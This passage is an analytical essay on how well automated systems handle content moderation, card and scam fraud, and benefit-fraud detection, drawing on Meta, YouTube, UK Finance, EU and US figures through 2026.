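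An audit can check whether a company calculated a number correctly, but a global average may still hide places where moderation barely works. One internal researcher estimated that Facebook caught less than 1 percent of hate speech in Afghanistan, according to CBS News. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, responded to the 2020 figure by estimating that daily users saw more than half a trillion hateful posts a year (Abril, 2020, *Facebook’s latest efforts to combat hate speech aren’t enough, ADL says*). That total presumably counts a post again each time someone sees it.

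### When the reviewers went home

In March 2020 the pandemic forced YouTube and Facebook to send many of their reviewers home and rely more on software. Normally, YouTube's reviewers checked the videos its software had flagged, and cleared millions of them every quarter. With far fewer reviewers, YouTube could either remove only the videos they had time to check or let the software remove videos unchecked. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to let the software remove more videos, knowing that some of them would be harmless.

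| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube: videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| YouTube: removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| YouTube: videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Facebook: action on hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Facebook: action on suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Instagram: action on suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
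| Instagram: action on child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0 million | 479,000 |

The share of YouTube appeals that succeeded rose from about 25 to 50 percent. Successful appeals show that at least 161,000 removals, or 1.4 percent of the total, were wrong. The true figure was probably higher, because people appealed fewer than 3 percent of removals. Mistakes were especially likely in areas where YouTube had deliberately accepted lower accuracy. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

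The jump in total removals is less dramatic than it looks, because the first quarter was a low starting point. TheWrap gives 5.6 million removals for that quarter and Tubefilter (2020) gives 6.1 million, but only the lower figure fits YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled. YouTube had removed 9 million videos in the second quarter of 2019, so the figure for the same quarter of 2020 was about 27 percent higher. The appeals are better evidence that accuracy suffered, and YouTube said that its systems were in some cases less accurate than human reviewers. By September it was bringing more reviewers back. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, said that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", Tubefilter reported.

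Facebook's results varied by type of content. Its software took action on more than twice as much hate speech as in the previous quarter, but Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, attributed this to new automation in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese and improvements in English, so the absence of reviewers was not the only change. Action on suicide and self-injury content fell by nearly half on Facebook and by almost four-fifths on Instagram, which Rosen attributed to having fewer reviewers. Posts about self-harm are poor candidates for automatic removal because they may be cries for help or may encourage others to harm themselves.

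Facebook's error rate is harder to estimate because the company offered almost no appeals. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) notes that Facebook restored 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorist content and 135,000 it had removed as organised hate, all without an appeal. Facebook also could not calculate the prevalence of nudity or graphic violence that quarter because it had prioritised removing harmful content over measuring it. The removal figures therefore do not show whether people saw more harmful material.

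Human reviewers are not a perfect standard either. Gizmodo describes an experiment in which Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague reported 300 posts they believed broke Facebook's rules. Moderators took down only about half. They may have left some of the others up by mistake, and some may have been within the rules. Identifying hate speech is a fuzzy task because people can disagree about how the same rule applies to the same post, and software trained on their decisions learns from those disagreements too.

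### Copies of known images

Known images of child sexual abuse pose a much simpler problem. Once a person has confirmed that an image shows abuse, software can calculate a hash, a string of digits that acts as its fingerprint. The platform calculates a hash for each new upload and checks it against a list of known ones. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so platforms also use hashes that stay nearly the same when the picture is resized or compressed.

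Hash-matching has clear right and wrong answers, because anyone authorised to compare the two images can see whether the software was right. A person makes the difficult judgement once, and the software applies it to every copy. Context matters much less than it does for hate speech, since no caption makes such an image acceptable. The method also produces few false alarms, because unrelated pictures very rarely have similar hashes. This is important when the target is rare.

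In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. Meta says over 2 million of them concerned photos and videos that people had shared or re-shared. In the first half of 2026, Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content worldwide and found more than 97 percent of it proactively, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026).

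That is almost the same proactive rate as for hate speech in 2021, and it also leaves out material that was never detected. A better reason to trust hash-matching is that anyone with a set of known images can alter them and count how many the software still recognises. Such a test would show that the tool works, but not that fewer children are being abused. A rise in reports could mean more abuse or better detection.

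Matching still requires people. Rosen wrote in 2020 that Facebook relied heavily on reviewers to examine child exploitation content and help improve the technology that finds "identical or near-identical" copies. A new photograph or newly generated video has no match until someone adds it to the list. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, says that her publication, Futurism, found that Meta failed to remove AI-generated videos of child abuse even after users had reported them. Matching also cannot recognise an adult grooming a child in conversation. Over 660,000 of Meta's reports in late 2025 concerned inappropriate interactions with children.

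### Meta's retreat in 2025

By 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, considered excessive enforcement a serious problem. On 7 January it announced changes meant to allow more speech. It focused proactive enforcement on illegal and severe material, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud, and cut back automated enforcement against lesser violations. In a report on its European services updated in June 2026, Meta (2026) said it was still evaluating how far to apply the changes there.

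Meta reported that it had halved its moderation mistakes in the United States by early 2025, and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 percent. This could have happened without any improvement in the software, since a company that removes less also makes fewer mistakes. Removing less should also leave more abuse online, but by Meta's figures the prevalence of abuse held steady in most areas.

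At least one outside group disagreed. In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter moderation, reported that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*). The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Hateful comments could multiply on some pages without much effect on a worldwide average of all views. Prevalence also counts only content that breaks the company's current rules, so material the company newly permits drops out of the figure even though people still see it. On the other hand, a campaign group may look where it expects to find abuse. Neither figure shows how much hate speech users as a whole encountered after the change.

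Meta told a UK parliamentary committee in 2026 that it could not give prevalence figures for misinformation, though it does for violations such as bullying (Meta, 2026).

### What 0.1 percent means

Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of content in the third quarter of 2025, out of a total it put at hundreds of billions of items. According to The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, Meta counted over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day across the two.

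Some of those removals may have been trivial, but the 0.1 percent rate is still a misleading guide to the risk. Most uploads are things like holiday photographs, which there is no reason to remove. If people posted twice as many of them, the error rate would halve even if the company made the same mistakes. Someone who writes about racism or a war is much more likely to use words and pictures that software associates with violations, so their risk could be far above the average. Estimating that risk would require Meta to publish error rates by subject and language.

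A three-month average can also hide a short failure. Meta reported that its mistake rate stayed consistent in late 2025, except during what it called a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives.

### Language models as reviewers

Meta next turned to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Older moderation classifiers learn from many labelled examples of one kind of violation. With a large language model, a company can instead supply the written rule, the post and the surrounding conversation, and ask whether the post breaks the rule. Large language models are therefore a more plausible tool for the nuances Zuckerberg described than anything Facebook had in 2018.

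In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, published in March 2026, Meta said it would deploy these AI systems over the next few years wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods. It would rely less on outside contractors, but people would keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts. In early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and helped cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80 percent. In a broader test, one system reduced views of ads containing scams and other serious violations by 7 percent, which suggests that gains can be much smaller when measured by what users see.

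None of these results concerns hate speech. Meta did say in the announcement that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online and can adapt to slang, code words and the meanings of emoji. That is very close to what Zuckerberg promised, but Meta gave no test figures for it. The clearest result since then is for nudity and sexual activity. Meta reported that their prevalence on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Over the same period, the prevalence of graphic violence rose from 0.15–0.16 to 0.20–0.21 percent, which Meta attributed to world events.

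The nudity figure needs some caution because Meta had said in March that AI would also help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. If Meta uses similar models to enforce the rule and to label the sample, any type of violating image that the models fail to recognise will stay online and go uncounted. Measured prevalence would then be too low. People would have to label part of the sample independently to detect this.

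With sixteen months left before April 2028, part of Zuckerberg's promise is settled. Facebook's tools find far more hate speech before users report it than they did in 2018, and hate speech became less prevalent while the company was improving them. We still don't know whether the tools judge linguistic nuance accurately. A convincing test would compare them with experienced reviewers on real posts in many languages, including quoted slurs and complaints about abuse, with a separate panel resolving disagreements among the reviewers. If the tools matched the reviewers in most languages, it would be fair to call the promise kept.

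Zuckerberg never promised to end the problem, and Meta does not claim to have ended it. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says of organised scams and influence campaigns that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." Nobody has refuted the engineer who wrote in 2019 that Facebook might never have a model that captured most harms, but "possibly never" cannot be scored as a forecast.

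### Fewer people to correct the mistakes

By June 2026 Meta had replaced human reviewers with language models for about half of review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*. Meta aimed to reach 90 percent or more for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, describes the plan as covering nearly all content decisions, which goes further than Wallace's account.

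In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change was causing errors with broad political consequences. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that layoffs had cut some moderation groups by half or two-thirds, and that the tools struggled with nuance, especially outside English. Dupré reports that one employee told the Guardian it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a complicated case. These employees see the failures firsthand, but their view may be skewed because they see more failures than successes and have watched colleagues lose their jobs.

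Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 percent more violations. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts and are right about 900 of them. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the new systems would wrongly remove 87 posts instead of 100 and correctly remove 990 instead of 900. Precision would rise from 90 to about 92 percent. That is an improvement, whereas YouTube made more mistakes when it relied on software in 2020.

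It is also small enough that the employees could be right about particular languages, since a model could do much better than people in English and worse in Amharic and still come out ahead on average. A model that misapplies a rule can also repeat the mistake across the whole platform before anyone notices, while a reviewer's mistake affects one queue of posts.

Repro Uncensored, an outside group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That is about six times the earlier rate, but the group learns only of cases that people bring to it, and some of the rise may be because more people have heard of it. Meta had said that humans would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, found in July that users could often appeal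 only through more AI.

A badly timed mistake can do harm even if the company corrects it quickly. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action to encourage early voting. Meta first blamed unusually high activity and the next day said that its automated security systems had reacted wrongly to an AI tool reading large numbers of posts. Because the error came from a security system, it is not evidence about how well language models judge posts. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts during the election. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. Wallace reports that the measures Meta listed for the electoral court included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising account.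 Most users could not get a person to check the software's decision that quickly.

### The Instagram account takeovers

The March announcement also introduced an AI support assistant that could carry out tasks such as resetting passwords. It was meant to fix a long-standing complaint that people locked out of their accounts on large platforms could not get anyone to help them. From about 17 April to 31 May 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in an AI-assisted recovery tool to take over Instagram accounts. Meta told the attorney general of Maine that up to 20,225 accounts were affected. It said the true number could be lower because some of the recovery attempts may have come from the accounts' real owners. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) reports that the attackers may have been able to see direct messages, contact details and dates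 of birth, though Meta didn't know what they had viewed.

Meta said a bug in a separate piece of code had kept the system from verifying that the person asking for access owned the account. If so, the language model was not at fault, and a conventional recovery form with the same bug could have failed in the same way. But Meta had let an automated system hand over accounts, and it took six weeks to discover that the ownership check was not working. The same March announcement had described an AI system that prevented an account takeover by detecting a login from a new location followed by a password change. Meta disabled the recovery tool, cancelled the password resets it had issued and made affected users secure their accounts again. It planned to repair the ownership check and audit similar systems on its other platforms before turning the tool back on.

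## Did automated fraud detection reduce payment fraud and scams?

Banks have used software that learns to spot suspicious card payments since the early 1990s, a decade before Graham wrote his spam filter. Its results are easier to measure than those of moderation, because most victims notice missing money and complain to their bank. In Britain, criminals stole 8.4p for every £100 spent on cards in 2016 and 5.7p in 2025. But people spent more, so total card losses fell by only 4 percent. Meanwhile, criminals took more money by persuading people to send it to them, which a system built to detect stolen cards can't easily stop.

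### How software scores a payment

HNC Software began selling a fraud detection system called Falcon to card issuers in 1992. At the time, many banks relied on rules written by their staff, such as a limit on the number of purchases in a day. Falcon used a neural network that learned from past payments which combinations of facts tended to accompany fraud.

The system turns each payment into a list of numbers, called features. They include the amount, the time, the type of shop and the country, and how far each of these departs from the cardholder's habits. A large electronics purchase at three in the morning is weak evidence of fraud if the customer often makes such purchases. The network weights the features, combines them in several steps and produces a score. Training adjusts the weights until past frauds tend to score high and honest payments low. The bank chooses a threshold, and its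 computers decline payments that score above it or hold them until someone has checked with the customer.

Current systems still compare a score with a threshold, but they use more data, often pooled from many banks. In a foreword to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body, the vendors BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe software that examines how customers behave, which can expose an intruder who has the right password. They say that AI lets banks identify and stop scams that manipulate customers, but that even the most advanced technology is not enough by itself. They promise a working tool but give no figure or deadline.

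Fraud is rare enough for false alarms to be a serious problem. In 2024, about 17 million of 111 billion payments with European cards were fraudulent, or one in 6,500, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. A bank that lowers its threshold for blocking payments stops more fraud but declines more legitimate payments, and whether that is worthwhile depends on who pays for the fraud it misses.

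A hypothetical bank handles a million payments, of which 150 are fraudulent. Each missed fraud costs £100, and each legitimate payment it declines costs the bank £5 in phone calls and lost business.

| Threshold | Frauds stopped | Honest payments declined | Bank's cost if it bears all fraud losses | Bank's cost if it bears 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring | 0 | 0 | £15,000 | £2,250 |
| High | 60 | 100 | £9,500 | £1,850 |
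| Medium | 105 | 700 | £8,000 | £4,175 |
| Low | 135 | 5,000 | £26,500 | £25,225 |

A bank that bears all the losses does best with the medium threshold. If customers bear 85 percent of the losses, the bank does best with the high threshold, and twice as many frauds succeed (90 instead of 45), even though the software is equally good.

More generally, let L be the loss from a fraud, s the share of that loss the bank bears, and C the cost of declining an honest payment. The bank saves money by declining any payment whose probability of fraud exceeds C / (C + sL). With the figures above, that threshold is 4.8 percent for a bank that bears every loss and 25 percent for one that bears 15 percent. If the bank bears nothing, the threshold is 100 percent, so it has no financial reason to decline any payment.

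### Less fraud per pound spent

UK Finance's figures cover cards issued in Britain, wherever criminals use them:

| | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud losses | £618.1 million | £594.9 million |
| Losses per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p |
| Cases | 1.8 million | 3.8 million |
| Average loss per case | £339 | £158 |
| Fraud that banks stopped | £986.0 million | £1,333.3 million |
| Share of attempted fraud stopped, by value | 61% | 69% |

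Losses per £100 spent fell for two reasons. Attempted fraud, meaning losses plus the fraud banks stopped, fell from about 21.8p to 18.5p per £100, and the share of it that succeeded fell from 39 to 31 percent. Better prevention therefore accounts for somewhat more than half of the improvement, and the fall in attempts relative to spending accounts for the rest. Prevention's effect could be larger if it also discouraged some attempts. However, the estimate relies on the banks' own valuation of the fraud they stopped.

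The first and last figures in this series are more reliable than those in between. UK Finance's ratios imply that card spending rose by 41 percent in 2018 and fell by 23 percent in 2019, which is hard to believe. Some of the early ratios may be off by a year relative to the losses, but correcting this would barely change the 2016 figure.

Whether the harm fell depends on which measure in the table one uses. Losses fell by a third relative to spending and only slightly in pounds, though by much more after adjusting for a decade of inflation. The number of cases doubled. UK Finance counts cards rather than people, so someone with two defrauded cards appears twice, but more customers now have the trouble of reporting a fraud and replacing a card, though banks refund almost all of them.

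In the European Economic Area, the value of all payment fraud rose by 17 percent in 2024 to €4.2 billion, while the EBA and ECB describe the fraud rate as stable at about 0.002 percent of the value of payments. That rounded rate could hide a large change, since anything between 0.0015 and 0.0025 percent would appear as 0.002. For cards alone, the rate was 0.033 percent, or about 3 cents per €100, and losses rose by 4 percent to €1.3 billion. Among large categories, fraud grew fastest in bank transfers, where it rose by 24 percent to €2.5 billion.

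### Chips and passcodes

Card security improved along with fraud scoring. A magnetic stripe holds fixed data, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, which makes a copy of the card much less useful. UK Finance credits chips for a long decline in counterfeit fraud that began in 2008. Losses fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, and the remaining fraud typically occurs in countries where shops and cash machines still accept the stripe.

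Card networks encouraged shops to install chip readers by changing who paid for fraud. In the United States, from October 2015, a shop without a chip reader generally had to pay for counterfeit fraud that a reader would have prevented. The shop could avoid this cost by buying a reader, without any improvement in fraud scoring.

Chips gave little protection to purchases made online or by phone. Fraud on these purchases cost £432.3 million in 2016 and £423.5 million in 2025, about 70 percent of British card losses in both years. To reduce it, European law introduced strong customer authentication, which requires two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. In 2024, card payments within the European Economic Area had twice the fraud rate without this check as with it. The rate was three times as high without the check when the company on the other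 side of the payment was outside the area.

These comparisons don't prove how much fraud the check prevents, because the payments that skip it differ in other ways. For bank transfers, there is more fraud among payments that used the check than among those that skipped it. The EBA and ECB explain that banks apply the check to larger and riskier transfers, while many exempt transfers are inherently safe, such as those between a customer's own accounts.

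One exemption provides rare data on how risk scoring performs. A bank with a low overall fraud rate may skip the second proof for an online payment of up to €500 if its software rates the risk as low. For card payments exempted this way, the fraud rate in 2024 was between 0.08 and 0.09 percent, close to the 0.091 percent average for all remote card payments. Scoring therefore spared many customers an extra step without unusually high losses, but the payments it rated safe were not noticeably safer than average. The bank that skipped the check was liable if a payment turned out to be unauthorised.

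No official data series isolates the long-run effect of fraud scoring. Chips in cards largely explain the fall in card counterfeiting, and scoring and authentication probably both helped hold down online fraud as online shopping grew.

Criminals also learned to get around authentication. They phone or message a cardholder, often pretending to be someone trustworthy, and talk them into revealing the one-time passcode. The criminals then use it to approve a purchase or add the card to a digital wallet on their own phone. UK Finance says passcodes have nevertheless helped reduce the average loss per case.

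Another method has two victims. A fraudster advertises a discounted product on a fake social media profile, and a shopper pays for it. The fraudster then buys the product from a real shop with card details stolen from someone else and keeps the shopper's money. The shopper may receive what they ordered and have no reason to complain.

### Persuading the customer to pay

In an authorised push payment scam, the victim logs in and sends the money themselves. They pass every check by the bank's software because their identity, phone and password are all genuine.

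| British losses | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised fraud | £783.8 million | £703.4 million | −10% |
| Authorised scams | £420.7 million | £576.4 million | +37% |
| Total | £1,204.6 million | £1,279.8 million | +6% |

Authorised losses rose unevenly, reaching £583.2 million in 2021, falling for two years and then rising again. The shift towards authorised fraud continued in the first half of 2026, when authorised losses rose 22 percent from a year earlier to £316 million and unauthorised losses fell 2 percent to £343.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

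The types of scam changed in a similar way. In 2020, more than half of authorised losses came from redirected payments, such as a house deposit that the buyer meant to send to a solicitor. Banks introduced a service that compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account, which can expose this trick. By 2025, redirected payments made up less than a quarter of the losses. In other scams, the victim pays the person they intend to, but for an investment or a product that doesn't exist. Losses from these scams rose by 35 percent in a year to £437 million. The name matches in these cases, and the customer may dismiss a warning because they trust the seller.

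Scammers often begin with small payments that look normal. Romance scams involve nearly ten payments on average, so by the time the sums become large, the recipient looks like a regular contact.

Bank staff who can see the customer have information that fraud detection software lacks. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to a British bank branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them there in a van and were waiting outside. A member of staff called the police, who arrested the two roofers on suspicion of fraud. A payment score might have flagged the amount, but it could not have taken into account that the roofers were waiting outside.

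The same shift occurred in continental Europe, where manipulation of the payer rose from 65 percent of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2023 to 74 percent in 2024. In a press release on the joint report, the EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed for, but that new methods will be needed against manipulation.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. The FTC told Congress that the 2024 figures were 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion. It told a separate hearing that investment scams accounted for $7.9 billion of the 2025 losses and that people impersonating a trusted person or organisation took $3.5 billion. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that credit cards were the payment method consumers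 mentioned most often, but that they lost the most money through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency. Scoring and refunds are best established for credit cards.

These totals depend on how many victims come forward. The commission has estimated that fraud may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. The Consumer Federation of America, a lobby group, used complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to estimate that online scams and crimes cost $148.2 billion in 2025. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026), that is over seven times what victims reported to the FBI, which implies about $20 billion in reported losses. Because so much fraud goes unreported, a rise in complaints could partly reflect a greater willingness to complain.

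It is unclear how much of the growth in scams came from displacement, the movement of criminals from a blocked method to an open one. The fall in redirected payments after banks began checking names is consistent with displacement, and so is the theft of passcodes. But social media, online marketplaces and cryptocurrency would have made scams easier even if card security had stayed as it was in 2016. The statistics count losses and don't track individual criminals, so they can't distinguish card thieves who switched to investment scams from newcomers.

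### Making British banks pay for scams

European banks have much less reason to stop scams than card fraud because customers bear more of the losses from scams. In 2024, customers bore about 85 percent of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers and 38 percent of those from card payments. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse most consumers who fall for a scam over the country's main instant payment system, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so a bank that lets criminals open accounts now shares the cost.

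The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to assess the first year. Losses from scams over the instant payment system were 21 percent lower than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. Losses per million pounds of payments on the system fell from £181 to £116.

Banks told the evaluators they had added monitoring of incoming payments, clearer warnings and the ability to hold risky transfers, in many cases because of the rule or sooner than they would have otherwise. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52 and 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 percent. Part of this difference may be chance, since a firm with an unusually bad year would probably improve somewhat anyway. But reductions this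 large, together with the interviews, make a reasonable case that the rule caused much of the fall. The rule applied to every bank at once, so the evaluators had no unaffected group for comparison.

Frontier Economics found that scam losses fell by 21 percent, while UK Finance reported a 19 percent rise for 2025. UK Finance dates each scam by when the bank closed the case, whereas Frontier Economics dated it by when the victim paid and counted only scams reported within six months. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the cases closed in 2025 began before the rule. The two sources broadly agree once investment scams are left out, but these are the largest category, and it was too early to tell whether they had fallen. Reporting delays will explain less of the difference as time passes, since any scam in the figures for early 2026 that predated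 the rule would already have been at least 15 months old.

Some of the fraud probably moved to payments the rule does not cover. Scam payments sent abroad rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025, and the consumer group Which? pointed to a sharp rise in transfers between accounts at the same bank. If all £39 million were displaced fraud, the net reduction would be £34 million a year, less than the £44–56 million a year that the rule cost banks in extra prevention and administration. That assumption is pessimistic, because some of the increase abroad would have happened anyway. The evaluators also argued that domestic scams would have increased without the rule, in which case it prevented more than £73 million.

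There is little sign so far that customers became careless because they expected a refund, which was one possible drawback of the rule. According to the regulator's own data (PSR, 2026), in the first 18 months banks rejected only 3 percent of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and they returned £316 million, or 88 percent of the money lost to scams within the rule's scope. Some banks said carelessness was difficult to prove, so the low rejection rate may understate it.

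### Scam advertising on Meta's platforms

Many scams start long before a payment reaches a bank. In 2025, 66 percent of British authorised scam cases began online and 17 percent by phone or text message, although the online cases were smaller and accounted for 32 percent of losses. UK Finance, which represents the banks that currently pay, wants technology companies to share the cost. It has an interest in that outcome, but Meta's internal documents support its argument that platforms can often see the fraud first.

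Horwitz (2025), a Reuters reporter, described documents in which Meta projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud. These brought in about $7 billion a year. Another 22 billion scam attempts a day, such as fake dating profiles and false listings on Facebook Marketplace, did not involve paid advertising.

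Meta's software had already flagged many of these advertisers, but Meta banned an advertiser only if the software put the probability of fraud at 95 percent or more. If those probabilities are accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers scored at 90 percent are fraudsters, and all 100 can keep advertising. By the formula for a bank's threshold, a 95 percent cut-off makes sense only if banning an honest advertiser costs Meta 19 times as much as leaving a fraudster in place.

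A ban can close a small business, while a declined card payment is usually a brief nuisance, so Meta had a good reason to demand more certainty than a bank does. Meta chose a milder option for suspected fraudsters who fell below its threshold for a ban, charging them more in the auctions that decide which advertisements people see. These "penalty bids", as Meta called them, made scams less profitable, but Meta also earned more from each scam advertisement that still won an auction. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall, which suggests that the penalties were not a way to make money.

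Other documents are harder to reconcile with a concern for honest advertisers:

- Small advertisers could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before a ban, while some large spenders collected more than 500 strikes and stayed.
- In 2023, safety staff estimated that users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent. The company hoped to reduce this to 75 percent.
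- In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, about $135 million over six months. Stone said this was a projection and not a hard limit.

If it had been a limit, and violating advertisements still brought in 10.1 percent of revenue, the team could have removed at most about 1.5 percent of the income from those advertisements, even without blocking any honest advertisers by mistake.

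Meta's staff also compared the income with the likely penalties and expected fines of up to $1 billion. The company earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the greatest legal risk. According to one document, this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. The same document said leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

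When a company missed a fraudster, other people bore most of the losses. In October 2024, someone hijacked the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Canadian air force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency investment. The recruiter estimated that Meta received over 100 reports about it. About a month later, the account was still online. A former colleague then called her to say that he had lost C$40,000, having thought he was dealing with a friend. By the time Meta took the account down, at least four other military colleagues had also lost money.

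The best evidence that Meta could have reduced the harm comes from its Chinese advertisers, who spent over $18 billion in 2024. About 19 percent of that paid for ads for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned material. Meta set up a dedicated team, and the share fell to 9 percent in the second half of 2024. Horwitz and Engen Tham reported in December 2025 that Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, after Zuckerberg gave input. By mid-2025 the share was back up to 16 percent. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

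Rob Leathern, who once led Meta's advertising integrity work, told Lazarus (*Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, 2025) that the company could measure each agency's violations and drop the worst agencies. Lazarus also reports that Meta had reinstated 4,000 suspended Chinese agencies, which brought in $240 million a year, about half of it from advertisements that broke Meta's rules.

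Better scores would not have caught every scam, because even perfect enforcement of Meta's written rules would have left some online. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23 percent violated its policies. The rest included fake concert tickets and job offers from people falsely claiming to represent large technology companies.

Meta disputed the overall picture. Stone called the 10.1 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. People may have seen fewer scams, or some may have stopped reporting them because nothing happened when they did.

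Meta later reported that it had removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone complained. That is about 436,000 a day, but this number can't be subtracted from the 15 billion, which counts every time an advertisement appears on someone's screen, and one advertisement can appear many times. The 92 percent is another proactive rate, so it excludes scam advertisements that Meta never removed. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* reports that Google removed 415 million scam advertisements in 2024 and interprets the difference as a sign that Meta does worse, but it could equally mean that Google attracts more scams. Platformer also notes that no platform publishes the prevalence of scams, the figure that would settle the question.

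Meta's choices fit the idea that an operator tolerates more fraud when others pay for it, and the British rule shows that banks try harder when they have to pay. But liability can't fully explain why fraud persists. Banks have long refunded most victims of card fraud, and they still lost almost £600 million to it in 2025. Meta also bears some of the cost, since users and honest advertisers may leave a site they don't trust. Criminals will also keep looking for ways around any threshold an operator sets.

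Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, 6 percent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 percent in 2027. The planned reduction shrinks from 2.8 percentage points in the first year to 0.2 in the last. Even if Meta met every target, more than a twentieth of its revenue would still come from advertisements that it prohibits.

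## What happened when governments automated the search for benefit fraud?

A government agency that wrongly accuses someone of benefit fraud doesn't risk losing a customer, as a bank does when it wrongly declines a card payment, because people who need unemployment benefit or help with childcare costs can't get it elsewhere. Agencies in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands used automated checks to look for people they had overpaid, and demanded money from tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt didn't reach even the first level of success, because they couldn't reliably tell who had been overpaid. In the Netherlands, the software's accuracy mattered less than a rule that turned small mistakes into ruinous debts.

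### Fraud findings without a reviewer

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided who qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. Bridge Michigan, a non-profit news site, reports that the state designed it to operate without human oversight. In effect, the state promised that a computer could judge fraud as reliably as a trained examiner.

The system flagged about 40,000 people, and from October 2013 to August 2015 it could issue a fraud finding without any employee looking at the case. In 2016 the agency reviewed more than 20,000 of these automatic decisions and found that 93 percent of the fraud findings were wrong. Dale (2023), a later director of the agency, repeated that figure in a letter to the state's auditor.

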